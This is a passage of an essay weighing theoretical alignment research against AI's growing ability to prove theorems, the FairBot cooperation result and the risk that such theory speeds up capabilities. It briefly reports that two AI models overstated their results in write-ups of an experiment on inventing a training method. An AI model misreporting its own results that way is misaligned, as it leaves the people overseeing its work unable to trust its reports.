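Manheim gives two more reasons to take slower scenarios seriously. First, people who forecast short timelines usually assume that attempts to restrain AI development will fail, and the AI Futures Project explicitly makes an exception for a deliberate slowdown. If governments impose one, researchers will have the extra years that theory needs. Second, even if practical methods and good policy are enough for the first human-level systems, Manheim expects them to fail for systems far beyond human ability. Early success would then give people more time, and they would badly need to use it to develop a deeper theory. The second argument is weaker if the human-level systems can be trusted to develop the theory themselves.

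### What cheap proofs change

AI has recently made proving theorems, one part of a theorist's job, much easier. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The conjecture, about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. A computer could check the proof line by line, and the community around the proof language Lean certified it the next day.

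Most of the work on a theory of heuristic agents consists of finding an exact statement to prove, and nobody has one. If AI can settle the Riemann hypothesis, a question mathematicians could not answer for more than 160 years, then proving a theorem about heuristic agents may soon take very little time or money. But the Riemann hypothesis was an exact statement from the beginning, so settling it would not show that AI can find one for heuristic agents.

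Levine gives an example of how different the two tasks can be. An AI tool for proving inequalities might return a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. A proof checker would accept the proof, because the mistake is in the definition of the tool's task.

Another of Levine's examples comes from the theory of programs that can read each other's code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects against a program that behaves identically if the code is written differently. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, this at first seems to create an endless regress, since each needs a proof about the other.

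A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves the problem. If a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of S exists, each program will find it and cooperate, so S is true. The system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S, and the two programs cooperate.

Researchers have since checked such results by computer and built a pipeline that automatically writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. The pipeline doesn't supply the idea of replacing CliqueBot's test with FairBot's, which came from noticing that identical code was the wrong condition for cooperation. Programs that search for proofs are also very different from heuristic agents, and nobody has yet found the right condition for heuristic agents.

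Some evidence suggests that current AI systems are much weaker at this inventive step. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method.

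The comparison is loose, because a training method isn't a definition. If anything, the models had an advantage, because they could run an experiment to score each idea, and no such score exists for a proposed definition of a goal. However, models are improving quickly, so a failure in October 2026 is weak evidence about what they will do in 2028.

Suppose a theory of heuristic agents would take ten years, six of them spent on definitions and four on proofs. If proofs took no time and nothing else changed, the work would still take six years. Faster proofs might also shorten the work on definitions. A theorist who proposes a definition in the morning could have a model search for absurd consequences and learn by evening that the definition attributes resentment to every thermostat. Many definitions have such consequences, and people now spend months finding them.

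In the logarithmic model, if AI makes every theorist five times as productive, the field's contribution becomes w × ln(5 × theorists), which equals w × ln 5 + w × ln(theorists). The gain of w × ln 5 is the same however many theorists there are, so the next theorist adds exactly as much as before, and the speedup alone doesn't justify hiring more. Faster proofs raise the priority of theory only if they raise its weight, w, for example because results would now arrive before the systems they are about. AI also writes code and runs experiments, which makes the empirical researchers with whom theorists are being compared more productive too.

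In a survey, Levine asks mathematicians to help make AI systems legible, steerable and cooperative, meaning that people can understand their internal concepts, predictably adjust their behavior and get good outcomes when many of them interact. Levine divides the production of an AI system into defining the desired behavior, measuring it, training the system, testing it and deploying it. Machine-learning researchers concentrate on training and testing, and engineers on deployment, so outsiders can contribute most to defining and measuring the desired behavior. If a company wants its recommendation system to benefit users but measures success by the time they spend on it, the system may make them angry or addicted.

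Each part of the survey ends with an open problem for mathematicians who know nothing about AI safety. One is to find how long a proof two FairBots must be able to search for before they cooperate. Because this problem is well-posed, AI may solve it before most readers have finished the background reading. Defining goals and beliefs in a way that lets engineers measure them would be a more lasting contribution, but that task isn't well-posed enough for Levine to set as an exercise.

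Still, the appeal strengthens the case for theory in one respect. When a mathematician moves to AI safety from number theory, no other area of safety research, such as interpretability, loses a researcher. Their work should therefore be compared with the number theory they would otherwise have done, which is a much lower bar than the 4.8 percent in the example. The appeal doesn't help a funder choose between two job applicants who already work in the field.

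### Whether a theory would speed up AI itself

A theory of how agents choose could also help companies build better agents, which would leave less time for safety research. Wei Dai gave up decision theory partly because of this worry. In a discussion of Manheim's defense, another researcher said they had withheld several ideas for more than a year because the ideas seemed too close to being useful for AI capabilities. The researcher asked how anyone could tell in advance whether studying the limits of planning would lead to more effective planners.

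Manheim considers mathematical research among the safest kinds of alignment work in this respect. That is plausible for theorems about ideal agents, but only because they have had so little practical use. A successful theory of heuristic agents would apply to real networks. Developers could use it to predict which rules training will strengthen, and then make agents more persistent or more skilled. Learning-rate transfer, one of the clearest successes of deep-learning theory, mainly makes large models cheaper to develop.

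Making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove this problem. Manheim was asked whether language models could speed up mathematical safety research, and he answered that general systems would probably help capabilities research at least as much, so their arrival would be a net loss.

The objection applies to most of the alternatives to theory too. A respondent to the 2025 survey raised it against forecasting which abilities emerge with scale, the area that ranked first. Anthropic's work on ethical reasoning also makes its models easier to sell, and an interpretability tool that explains a failure helps engineers fix it, whether or not the failure was dangerous. The objection therefore changes the ranking only if some kinds of research advance capabilities much more than others for the same gain in safety, and nobody has measured this for any of them.
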